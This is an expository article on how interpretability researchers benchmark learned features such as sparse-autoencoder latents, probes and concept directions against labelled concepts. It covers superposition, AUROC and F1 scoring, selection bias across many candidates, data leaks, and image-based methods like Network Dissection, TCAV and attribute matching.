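# Concept-level benchmarks for evaluating learned features in interpretability

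## Learned features, concepts and the methods that find them

A concept-level benchmark tests claims that a pattern in a neural network's internal activity stands for a concept people can name, such as a striped belly or the Golden Gate Bridge. These claims come from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Interpretability methods now produce millions of candidate patterns, which researchers call learned features. For each concept, a benchmark supplies labelled examples and scores a feature on examples that were not used to fit or choose it.

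*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a well-known feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that activates most strongly almost exclusively on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also activates on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and on relevant images, although the method that found it used only text. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its highest value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. These results raise the question of whether the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

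The Golden Gate Bridge feature activates most strongly on text about the bridge, but it also activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge, by the researchers' own ratings. The post compares the feature's name to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour, and that setting very weak ones to zero has little effect. The two sides largely agree on the data but disagree about what is required for a feature to stand for a concept.

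### Activations, directions and crowded neurons

For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called the activation. This list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In some layers each entry passes through its own nonlinear step, and such an entry is called a neuron. Many neurons in the early layers of the vision model InceptionV1 each stand for one thing, such as a curve. Such neurons are rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

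The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that a feature is a direction, so an activation is a weighted sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of a feature and $x_i$ is its strength. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. In their opening example, a network has to represent five features in two dimensions. If the features are nearly always present, the network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. If each is absent 90% of the time, it keeps all five and arranges them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature firing at strength 1 looks like its neighbour firing at 0.31 (the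 cosine of 72 degrees). This overlap is tolerable when features seldom fire together, because a later nonlinear step can cut off small values. The drawback is that no feature has a neuron to itself.

Neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token after A with certainty but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Because the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, ordinary training can produce it.

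### The sparse autoencoder

If single neurons are the wrong place to look, one can search for directions instead. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that does this without labels. It rebuilds activations from a stock of units, called latents, of which only a few may be active at once. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation with $D$ entries and let the autoencoder have $F$ latents, usually far more than $D$. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder computes how strongly latent $i$ fires:

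$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of weights and $c_i$ an offset. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either silent or positive. The decoder then adds up one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ per latent, starting from a fixed vector $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

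Training adjusts all of these weights, offsets and directions so that the following loss becomes small on average:

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activation. The second penalizes every active latent, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. The second term includes the length of the decoder direction because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty, without changing its output, by making $f_i$ tiny and the direction long. The full set of latents for a layer is called its dictionary.

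Sparsity, meaning that nearly all the strengths are zero, often makes it possible to recover $F$ strengths from $D$ numbers when $F$ is larger than $D$. Without it, infinitely many combinations of strengths fit the same numbers. This approach assumes that any given stretch of text involves only a few of the things a model can represent. Sparsity also makes explanations more useful to human readers. Zhang and Wang (2026) remark in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that an explanation with a thousand terms would be useless even if each term were clear.

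Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and together these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The pressure to keep few latents active also has side effects that matter for scoring. Feature splitting divides one concept among several latents. For example, a "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. In feature absorption, a general latent does not fire where a more specific one does. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent for words beginning with S that does not fire on "short". A latent for that word fires instead and also carries the information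 that it begins with S.

### The methods it competes with

With labelled examples there are much simpler ways to get a direction. Difference in means takes the average activation $h$ over the positive examples, $H^+$, and subtracts the average over the negative ones, $H^-$:

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-} h$$

A new activation's score is then $h\cdot\mathbf{w}$. A linear probe uses the same product, but converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-h\cdot\mathbf{w}})$, and is trained to find the $\mathbf{w}$ that gives the true labels the highest probability. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares these forms of both methods with sparse autoencoders. Both methods need labels for every concept. A dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, but only has to be trained once, and it provides millions of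 directions, including some for concepts nobody thought to label. Templeton and colleagues also report that directions they made by subtraction, using the same few examples that they had used to find a latent, were uninterpretable and mostly failed to steer the model. They limit this claim to cases with few examples.

Principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation are older methods related to the autoencoder. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) write both as one problem. Each example's activations form a row of a matrix $\mathbf{A}$, which is approximated as $\mathbf{A}\approx\mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^{\top}$. The columns of $\mathbf{V}$ are concept directions, and $\mathbf{U}$ records how much of each direction every example contains. Principal components must be perpendicular,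 and they follow the directions in which the data vary most. They reconstruct activations best but can miss a concept that every example shares. In a set of dog pictures, for example, the dog's head may not vary enough to register. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative entries in $\mathbf{U}$ or $\mathbf{V}$, so it builds each activation by adding parts. In tests on three image classifiers, it reconstructed activations slightly less well than principal component analysis, but its directions were much more stable across subsets of images.

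Neither factorisation needs concept labels, but researchers often use labels to choose the data. Fel and colleagues factorise images of one class at a time, and Wu and colleagues compute principal components from positive examples only. Researchers also use labels with a sparse autoencoder when they look for the latent that represents a particular concept, such as bridges.

Concept bottleneck models build the concepts into the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one part, $g$, to predict named concepts from the input, and another, $f$, to predict the final answer from those concepts alone, so that $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. Their joint version minimises the error on the answer plus $\lambda$ times the errors on the concepts. The bottleneck holds ten clinical variables for knee x-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and 112 attributes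 for photographs of 200 bird species. A radiologist who sees that a supposed spur is an artefact can correct that value and see how the predicted grade changes. This method needs the most labelling of all, since the training data must include concept labels as well as answers. A unit may also encode more than its name suggests. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe concept leakage, in which the concept values carry other information that helps predict the final answer.

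### Three meanings of "meaningful"

When people call a feature meaningful, they may mean that it agrees with a human label, that the model uses it, or that it is one of the units the model actually computes with. A feature can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

**Agreement with a label** is the easiest to score, and two measures are common. One, AUROC, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If a latent activates at 9, 6 and 2 on three texts about the bridge, and at 4, 1 and 0 on three other texts, the bridge text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs (all except 2 against 4), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

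F1 needs a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the latent fires at all. Suppose ten of 100 texts are about the bridge, and a latent fires on eight texts, six of them about the bridge. Precision, the share of firings that are correct, is 6/8 = 0.75. Recall, the share of bridge texts on which the latent fires, is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2\times0.75\times0.60/(0.75+0.60) = 0.67$. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how rare the concept is. If there were 900 other texts instead of 90 and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the latent would fire wrongly on 20 texts instead of two. F1 would fall to 0.33, while the expected AUROC would not change.

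The ratings of the Golden Gate feature measure precision. Templeton and colleagues say that they had more trouble measuring recall, because it is hard to collect texts about a concept in an unbiased way. This gap matters because a latent can have a respectable F1 and still miss examples of its concept. The S latent, for example, misses "short" but has an F1 of 0.81. Label agreement is also limited because a network may have learned something for which people have no word. Elhage and colleagues therefore decline to define features as human concepts, giving the example of a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might learn before chemists discover it.

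**Use by the model** is a separate question, because an activation can contain information that no later layer reads. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, criticizes early probing work for largely assuming that models use the information probes find. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore suggests using probes to generate hypotheses and other methods, especially interventions, to confirm them. The two main kinds of intervention are steering, which pushes activations along a feature while the model generates text, and ablation, which removes the feature to see what changes.

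Templeton and colleagues ablated latents while Claude 3 Sonnet completed a short text in which John says he wants to be alone, ending with "John feels". The two latents that did most to favour "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. When latents were ranked by how strongly they fired, the sadness latent fell below those for the "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone". Strong firing is thus a poor guide to what the model relies on. The bridge experiment is weaker evidence of use than it looks, because it drove the feature to ten times its natural maximum. Later layers evidently respond to that direction when it is very large, but the experiment does not show what the feature does at the strengths it has in ordinary text.

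**Being a real unit of the computation** is the most ambitious claim. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say the set of units would have to be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. One of their examples shows why sparse autoencoders have trouble meeting this standard. In it, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only "blue square". If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and of length 1, both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the sparsity penalty is $\lambda\times 2$ for the six and $\lambda\times\sqrt{2}$, about $1.41\lambda$, for the nine. Training therefore favours "blue square" even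 if the network handles colour and shape separately. Something similar happened in practice when Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a first, and a latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Real language models have no answer key for settling such cases, because they are trained to predict text and nobody specifies which internal units they should form. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, stress that many different dictionaries reconstruct a model's activations equally well, and that small changes in an autoencoder's size or sparsity can produce a very different dictionary. A low training loss is not enough to choose among them, since, as Templeton and colleagues concede, it is only a proxy for what they want. It is also impossible to check that a list of units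 is complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton's team found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

It is uncertain whether a model has a true list of features to find. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single direction. Rocchi and colleagues propose a partial substitute for such a list. They take the directions that a concept bottleneck model has learned from human labels and test whether a few of a dictionary's latents can reconstruct them. Failure is a reason to doubt the dictionary. If it passes, it has recovered the concepts people thought to label, but the test does not check its other latents.

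## Fitting on one part of a task and scoring on another

There is no ground truth for a whole dictionary, so benchmarks test features one concept at a time against labelled examples. If researchers pick a latent because it fits certain texts, its score on those texts is weak evidence that it matches the concept. Better evidence comes from its score on texts they didn't use to choose it, and much of the work of designing a benchmark is keeping the two sets of texts separate.

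### From a dictionary to a score

A test of whether a sparse autoencoder has learned the Golden Gate Bridge runs roughly like this:

1. Train a dictionary on unlabelled text, or download one.
2. Collect texts that mention the bridge and texts that do not, and set some of each aside as test data.
3. Use the rest, called selection data, to find the latent or handful of latents that best separates the two groups.
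4. On the same data, set the level at which the latent counts as having detected the bridge. For a steering test, set how hard to push.
5. Freeze all of these choices.
6. Score the latent on the test data.
7. Repeat with other concepts and average the scores.

Other methods rely more on the labelled examples. A linear probe is fitted to them to find its direction, whereas the autoencoder's directions are already fixed and the examples are used only to choose among them.

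| Method | Learned without labels | Fitted to labelled examples | Chosen on selection data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | nothing | the direction | threshold, steering strength |
| Linear probe | nothing | the direction | threshold, steering strength, penalty on large weights |
| Single latent | the dictionary | nothing | which latent, threshold, steering strength |
| Probe on several latents | the dictionary | one weight per latent | which latents, how many, penalty on large weights |
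| Concept bottleneck model | nothing | the whole network | weight of the concept errors in the loss |

Benchmarks that report only AUROC can skip the threshold.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) adds a term to the autoencoder's loss that penalises changes in what linear probes can read from an activation. Deshpande fixed the rule for choosing this term's weight in advance, applied it to short training runs on one stretch of text, and froze that weight before training the final versions and scoring them on another stretch.

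A downloaded dictionary still needs selection data because it does not come with a reliable map from concepts to latents. Public catalogues attach machine-written labels to latents, so a researcher can look up a concept such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Wu and colleagues compared this method with selection on labelled data for 500 concepts. The latents with matching labels had an average AUROC of 0.695 on test data. Choosing the latent with the highest AUROC on 144 labelled training examples raised the test average to 0.917, but this score depends on labels as much as a probe's does. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) note in the comparison of methods in *MAxBench* that their autoencoder saw no labels in training, but that they used positive and negative examples to choose its latents.

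The evidence used to choose a latent also has to suit the test. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent most strongly associated with the task barely changed this probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but more generally, latents chosen by their estimated effect on the output had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than latents chosen by correlation or by probe weights. A latent may therefore do badly at steering only because it was chosen for detection.

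### The best of 16,384 useless latents

A dictionary offers so many candidates that the best of them will look good even if none has anything to do with the concept. Suppose the selection data consist of 72 positive and 72 negative examples, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, and that a latent's values are unrelated to the labels. Its AUROC is then 0.5 on average. If no two examples tie, the variance is

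$$\sigma^2=\frac{n_++n_-+1}{12\,n_+n_-}=\frac{145}{12\times72\times72}\approx0.00233,$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. The standard deviation is the square root, about 0.048.

An AUROC of 0.69 is thus almost four standard deviations above guessing. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, a useless latent gets that far about once in 24,000 tries. But a dictionary of 16,384 latents gets 16,384 tries, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

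$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{24{,}000}\right)^{16{,}384}\approx0.49.$$

So the winner typically scores about 0.69. On fresh examples its expected AUROC is 0.5 again, because nothing about its luck carries over.

More labelled examples reduce this effect much faster than a bigger dictionary increases it. The typical winner reaches 0.73 with 64 times as many latents (about a million), but only about 0.60 with the original 16,384 latents and four times as many examples of each kind. Very small selection sets don't work. Five positive and five negative examples can be ranked in 252 ways if examples of the same kind are treated as interchangeable, and one of these rankings puts every positive above every negative. About 65 of 16,384 useless latents would therefore score an AUROC of exactly 1.

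Real latents violate the assumptions, mostly in ways that make high scores by chance less likely. Feature splitting produces families of similar latents, so they are not independent, and 16,384 of them give fewer chances of a lucky score than 16,384 independent tries would. They also produce many ties, because a sparse latent is zero on most texts. A latent that fires on only $m$ of the 144 examples can score at most $0.5+m/144$, even if all $m$ are positives, so it must fire on at least 28 to reach 0.69. When selecting latents, Wu and colleagues score each passage by the latent's highest value on any token, which makes ties less common because one firing anywhere in the passage gives it a nonzero score.

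Positive and negative texts may also differ in length, subject or author. A latent that responds to one of these differences, rather than to the concept, will keep its high score on fresh examples from the same source. The calculation can understate the problem because it assumes that a latent unrelated to the concept scores well only by chance.

Researchers can measure the effect of luck by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports such a test for the latent with the largest difference in mean activation between two classes of prompt. The largest difference averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles. With the real labels it was 31.55, which is far too large to be explained by luck.

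The margin is often much narrower. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched the attention heads of the language model Mistral-7B for the one whose arrangement of demographic groups best matched the groups' answers in real surveys. The model has 1,024 of these heads, which carry information between tokens. When the labels were shuffled, one search in twenty still found a head with a correlation of at least 0.34 to 0.46, depending on which attributes defined the groups. For groups defined by age and party, the best head's correlation was 0.74 in the data used to find it and 0.59 to 0.63 in held-out checks. For race and religion, the correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

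Researchers need to repeat the search after every shuffle. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) compares this with choosing a winner first and shuffling afterwards, which takes less compute. With no real effect and eight candidates, far fewer than the thousands in a dictionary, choosing first produced false positives 24% of the time, compared with 4% when the search was repeated.

Researchers who want to select many latents can instead limit the expected share of false picks. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, paired each of 512 latents in a small language model with a synthetic counterpart. The counterparts approximate the real latents' correlations with one another but carry no extra information about a text's sentiment label. Enkhbayar kept the 129 latents that outscored their counterparts by enough to hold the expected share of false picks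 to 10%. This guarantee relies on treating the latents as normally distributed, a doubtful approximation because their values are often exactly zero.

### What the test examples share with the others

Testing on fresh examples from the same source as the selection data reveals features that scored well by chance, but it misses features that rely on a shortcut, because the shortcut also works on the fresh examples. Finding shortcuts requires test data that deliberately differs from the selection data.

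A latent that responds to the word "bridge" will separate texts about the Golden Gate Bridge from texts about cookery, so a test also needs hard negatives, such as texts about other bridges or the card game. If half the negatives are hard and the latent fires on them as strongly as on the positives, its AUROC cannot exceed 0.75. Wu and colleagues include hard negatives only in their test data, so no method can learn from them.

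Other tests hold out some members of a concept. Appapogu and colleagues, for example, leave out either animals scattered across categories or a whole category, such as birds. A direction computed from texts about lions, turtles and salmon may represent animals in general or only those three, and testing it on more texts about lions cannot show which. Leaving out a whole category is the harder test, because with scattered omissions the fitting data still includes close relatives of each missing animal.

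One can also keep the concept and change its context. Robbani chose heads using three prompt phrasings and scored them on a fourth. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects latents by how they respond to changes in a text. It distinguishes between testing them on new instances of the kinds of change used for selection and testing them on a kind that selection never included. A latent that passes only the first, easier test may be tied to a particular kind of edit.

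The largest changes affect the whole distribution of texts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) fits probes on one kind of text and tests them on another. Some tests change the language, and others replace historical figures with cartoon characters. The selection data no longer resemble the test data, so they are a poor guide for choosing settings or methods, and the paper therefore compares one fixed autoencoder probe with one ordinary probe. Failure is also harder to interpret. A latent that detects "living room" only in English represents something narrower than the concept, but a latent for politicians might reasonably not activate on a cartoon character.

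The choice between these tests depends on the claim. Someone who wants to filter one collection of documents only needs to test on new documents from that collection. Testing the claim that a latent stands for animals requires animals that were not used to choose it.

### Tasks that treat every method alike

The list of concepts can favour one method. Wu and colleagues drew theirs from machine-written labels for the latents of Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders. Every concept on such a list has at least one candidate latent, so the test cannot show which concepts the dictionary lacks. For example, a list drawn from the labels of Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would have omitted the London boroughs that the dictionary lacked. Labels can also be wrong, and these mistakes lower the dictionary's score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels often describe particular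 tokens rather than broader ideas, and attribute part of the autoencoders' poor results to them. A list chosen independently of the labels, such as animals, countries and plants, avoids both problems but may contain concepts that the model barely represents. Including a probe on the raw activations helps because it shows whether the information is there.

Methods should also get the same number of labels. This tests how useful 144 labelled examples are when someone else has already trained the dictionary. It does not equalize the total data and compute, because the autoencoder has already seen an enormous amount of unlabelled text.

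Always answering "no" gives 50% accuracy when half the examples are positive and 99% when only 1% are. Balanced classes make scores easier to read, but they hide the false alarms that a feature would produce in ordinary text, where most concepts are rare. Wu and colleagues therefore report F1 both on balanced data and after adding 3,600 negatives, so that about 1% of the examples are positive.

Comparisons are far more precise when every method is scored on the same concepts and the same test examples. Suppose scores vary between concepts with a standard deviation of 0.10, because some concepts are harder, while the gap between two methods on a given concept varies by only 0.02. With 100 concepts per method, the standard error of the average gap is 0.014 if the methods are tested on separate sets of concepts and 0.002 if they share the same set.

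Ablation tests can break this pairing without anyone noticing. Researchers usually switch off a latent and measure the effect at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token then differs between dictionaries, even for nearly identical latents. Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting point, so that a given latent meant the same thing in each. Apparent disagreement between them accounted for 7.6% of the variance in one case and 11.9% in another. Almost all of this disagreement disappeared when Noël measured every dictionary at the same token.

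### Averaging over families of tasks

A plain average over tasks gives the most weight to the kind of task the benchmark contains most of. One dataset about athletes can supply a separate task for each sport, although all of them test much the same ability. If a method gains 0.03 on each of 12 such tasks and loses 0.01 on each of four unrelated ones, its average gain over the 16 tasks is 0.02. If the 12 related tasks are first averaged into one family score, and each unrelated task counts as its own family, the method has an average loss of 0.002 over the five families.

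Related tasks also make an average look more certain than it is. The tasks may share texts, so a quirk in those texts shifts all their scores together, and 12 such tasks provide less information than 12 independent ones.

Deshpande deals with both problems in a comparison of two autoencoders on 113 tasks. One has the extra loss term, and the other is an ordinary autoencoder matched to it in reconstruction error and sparsity. For each task, a probe may use five latents. Deshpande repeats the probing with ten random seeds and averages the scores within each task, then averages the tasks within each of 60 families, and finally averages the families. To estimate the uncertainty, Deshpande resamples the 60 families with replacement 10,000 times and recomputes the average each time. A missing result stops the analysis, so nobody can improve the average by dropping awkward tasks.

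The new autoencoder's average AUROC was 0.0039 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.0012 to 0.0069 lower. But it did better in 29 of the 60 families, so we can infer little from the average about how the two would compare on any particular concept. The interval accounts for the choice of families but not for variation between training runs, since Deshpande trained only one pair of autoencoders for this test. That variation can matter more than a gap of this size. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that on many measures, retraining the same four designs with a different seed changed which one scored best.

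### Leaks

Test data can influence a result even when researchers have split their examples properly. The simplest way is for them to try several settings and report the one with the best test score. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that anyone who trains probes on many autoencoders and picks the best by test score could wrongly conclude that autoencoders beat the alternatives. In their main comparison, they choose among methods on validation data before using the test data. However, they used average test scores in their preliminary search to decide which autoencoders to study. This could only have helped the autoencoders, which still gave no consistent advantage, so it does not undermine the conclusion.

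In other work, such leaks affect the comparison between methods. Appapogu and colleagues report each method at whichever number of dimensions gave it the highest mean score. This gives methods that can use several dimensions up to five chances at a high score, compared with one for methods limited to a single direction. Wu and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises F1 and mention no separate data for this step. They choose steering strengths on half of the instructions and score them on the other half, but the strengths are multiples of activation values from the detection test data. These advantages are small compared with a free choice among 16,384 latents, but they can matter when two methods have similar scores.

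Test texts can also come from the same generator as the selection texts. In the data of Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes the positive examples for both training and testing, while the smaller Gemma model under study writes the ordinary negatives. A feature can then score well by detecting which model wrote the text. A classifier that used only word counts, with no access to activations, had an average AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.917 for the selected latents. A feature can also score well by detecting subject matter. All the positives for a mathematical concept answer mathematical instructions, but only 15% of the ordinary negatives do, so a latent that only detected mathematics could reach an AUROC of 0.925 on the training data. The hard negatives offer some protection because GPT-4o mini writes those too, but texts by human authors would be a better check.

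The third leak occurs when the dictionary's training text includes the test passages, because some latents may then fit those passages unusually well. The autoencoder is trained without the labels, so this is less serious than training a probe on the test set, but it can still exaggerate how well the latents work on new text. People who download a dictionary often cannot rule out this overlap.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) avoids the problem by training its own autoencoders on 60% of the data. It uses another 20% to match each latent with the next token that is most overrepresented when the latent is active, and the last 20% to test whether ablating the latent harms predictions of that token more than other predictions. Among the most strongly associated latents, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control latents that had similar levels of activity and were tested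 on the same tokens. The associations were clearly not just chance, but over half of them did not predict what the latent does in the model.

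## Matching features to labelled images

Image datasets can have very detailed labels, such as an outline of every lamp in a photograph or a part-by-part list of a bird's markings. Researchers can test a learned feature against each label. They were scoring the units of image networks this way years before they trained sparse autoencoders on language models.

### Single units and trained directions

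Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether single units in image classifiers stand for concepts. They merged several labelled datasets into one, called Broden, whose concepts range from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of its labels mark individual pixels. The method scores a unit in five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each location.
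2. Set a threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, add up the area that is both marked and labelled, and divide it by the area that is either. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
5. Assign the unit its best concept, and call it a detector if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

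A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its detectors cover.

The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low, equivalent to an F1 of about 0.08, but the method also limits how high scores can go. Each unit marks only 0.5% of the total area, so a unit that marked only grass would have an IoU of about 0.1 if grass covered 5% of the area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

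The same images are also used to choose each unit's concept and to score the match. Each unit gets the best of more than a thousand concepts, so some units could match by luck. In a control experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in a layer of the classifier AlexNet with 256 random perpendicular directions in the same space. The rotated layer contains the same information, and each direction has as many chances to match a concept by luck, but it had 80% fewer unique detectors. The original units were therefore special in some way, and luck could not explain most of their matches.

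Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, started from the concept instead of the unit. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures whether a concept such as stripes affects a classifier's score for a class such as zebra. They fit a linear probe that separates striped images from random ones, and take its direction $\mathbf{v}$. For each zebra image $x$ with activation $f(x)$, they compute how the zebra score $h$ would change after a tiny step in that direction:

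$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Training on any set of images, even a random one, yields some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, this test removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for classifying images as zebras.

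The TCAV paper also includes a test in which the right answer was approximately known. The researchers wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions that differed in how often the captions were correct. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. But when 50 people used saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

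TCAV has two weaknesses that repeated runs do not fix. It counts only the sign of $S(x)$, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect gets a perfect score. It also changes only the random images between runs, so any bias in the concept images affects all 500 runs. For example, if every striped object was photographed outdoors, the direction may partly represent being outdoors.

### Matching latents to attributes

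In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match sparse autoencoder latents to labels, then test the matches by changing the images. They train the autoencoders on activations from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and from DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They use one activation vector per image. The concepts come from two datasets. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled for 312 attributes such as a striped belly. COCO has everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

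For each image, the method records only whether each latent fires at all. Klotz and colleagues ignore the strength of firing because they want to penalise a latent that represents one thing when it fires weakly and another when it fires strongly. Under this rule, the Golden Gate Bridge latent's weak firings on irrelevant text would all count as false alarms.

The simplest way to match is one-to-one: for each attribute, take the latent with the highest F1. But feature splitting can divide "striped belly" between a latent for stripes and another for bellies, or among latents that each cover some of the birds. Klotz and colleagues therefore introduce Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, which builds a small coalition of latents for each attribute:

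1. Start with an empty coalition, and list all the images that have the attribute as uncovered.
2. Find the latent whose firings best match the uncovered images.
3. Add it on trial. The coalition fires wherever at least one of its members fires.
4. Compute the coalition's F1 against the full list of images with the attribute. If it has not improved, drop the new latent and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the latent, cross off the images on which it fires, and return to step 2 until the coalition reaches its maximum size, normally three.

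Suppose that there are eight images and that the attribute is present in images 1 to 4.

| Detector | Fires on images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Latent B | 3, 4, 7 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

With only A and B to choose from, the procedure picks A, which leaves images 3 and 4 uncovered. B matches those two with an F1 of 0.80, and adding it raises the coalition's F1 from 0.67 to 0.89. (The paper's equation for the final score joins the latents with AND, which would give zero here because A and B never fire together. Its text and algorithm use OR.)

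Now add a latent C that fires on images 1 to 7. Its F1 is 0.73, so it beats A to the first place. No images remain uncovered, and the coalition is stuck at 0.73, since further latents can add firings but cannot remove C's three false alarms. For this reason, Klotz and colleagues prefer to choose latents by a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision $P$ than to recall $R$:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

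With $\beta=0.5$, A scores 0.83 and C only 0.63. The procedure then picks A and B and reaches a score of 0.89. A latent that misses some images does little harm, because another latent can cover them.

The MATCHScore is the average F1 over all attributes. Even useless detectors score well above zero. For example, if an attribute is present in 10% of images, a detector that always fires has an F1 of 0.18. Having more candidates also raises the score, because each attribute is matched to the best latent, even if all 16,384 are useless. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues run the same matching on a randomly initialised, untrained autoencoder of the same size and subtract its score. The untrained score rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 latents for both models and both datasets.

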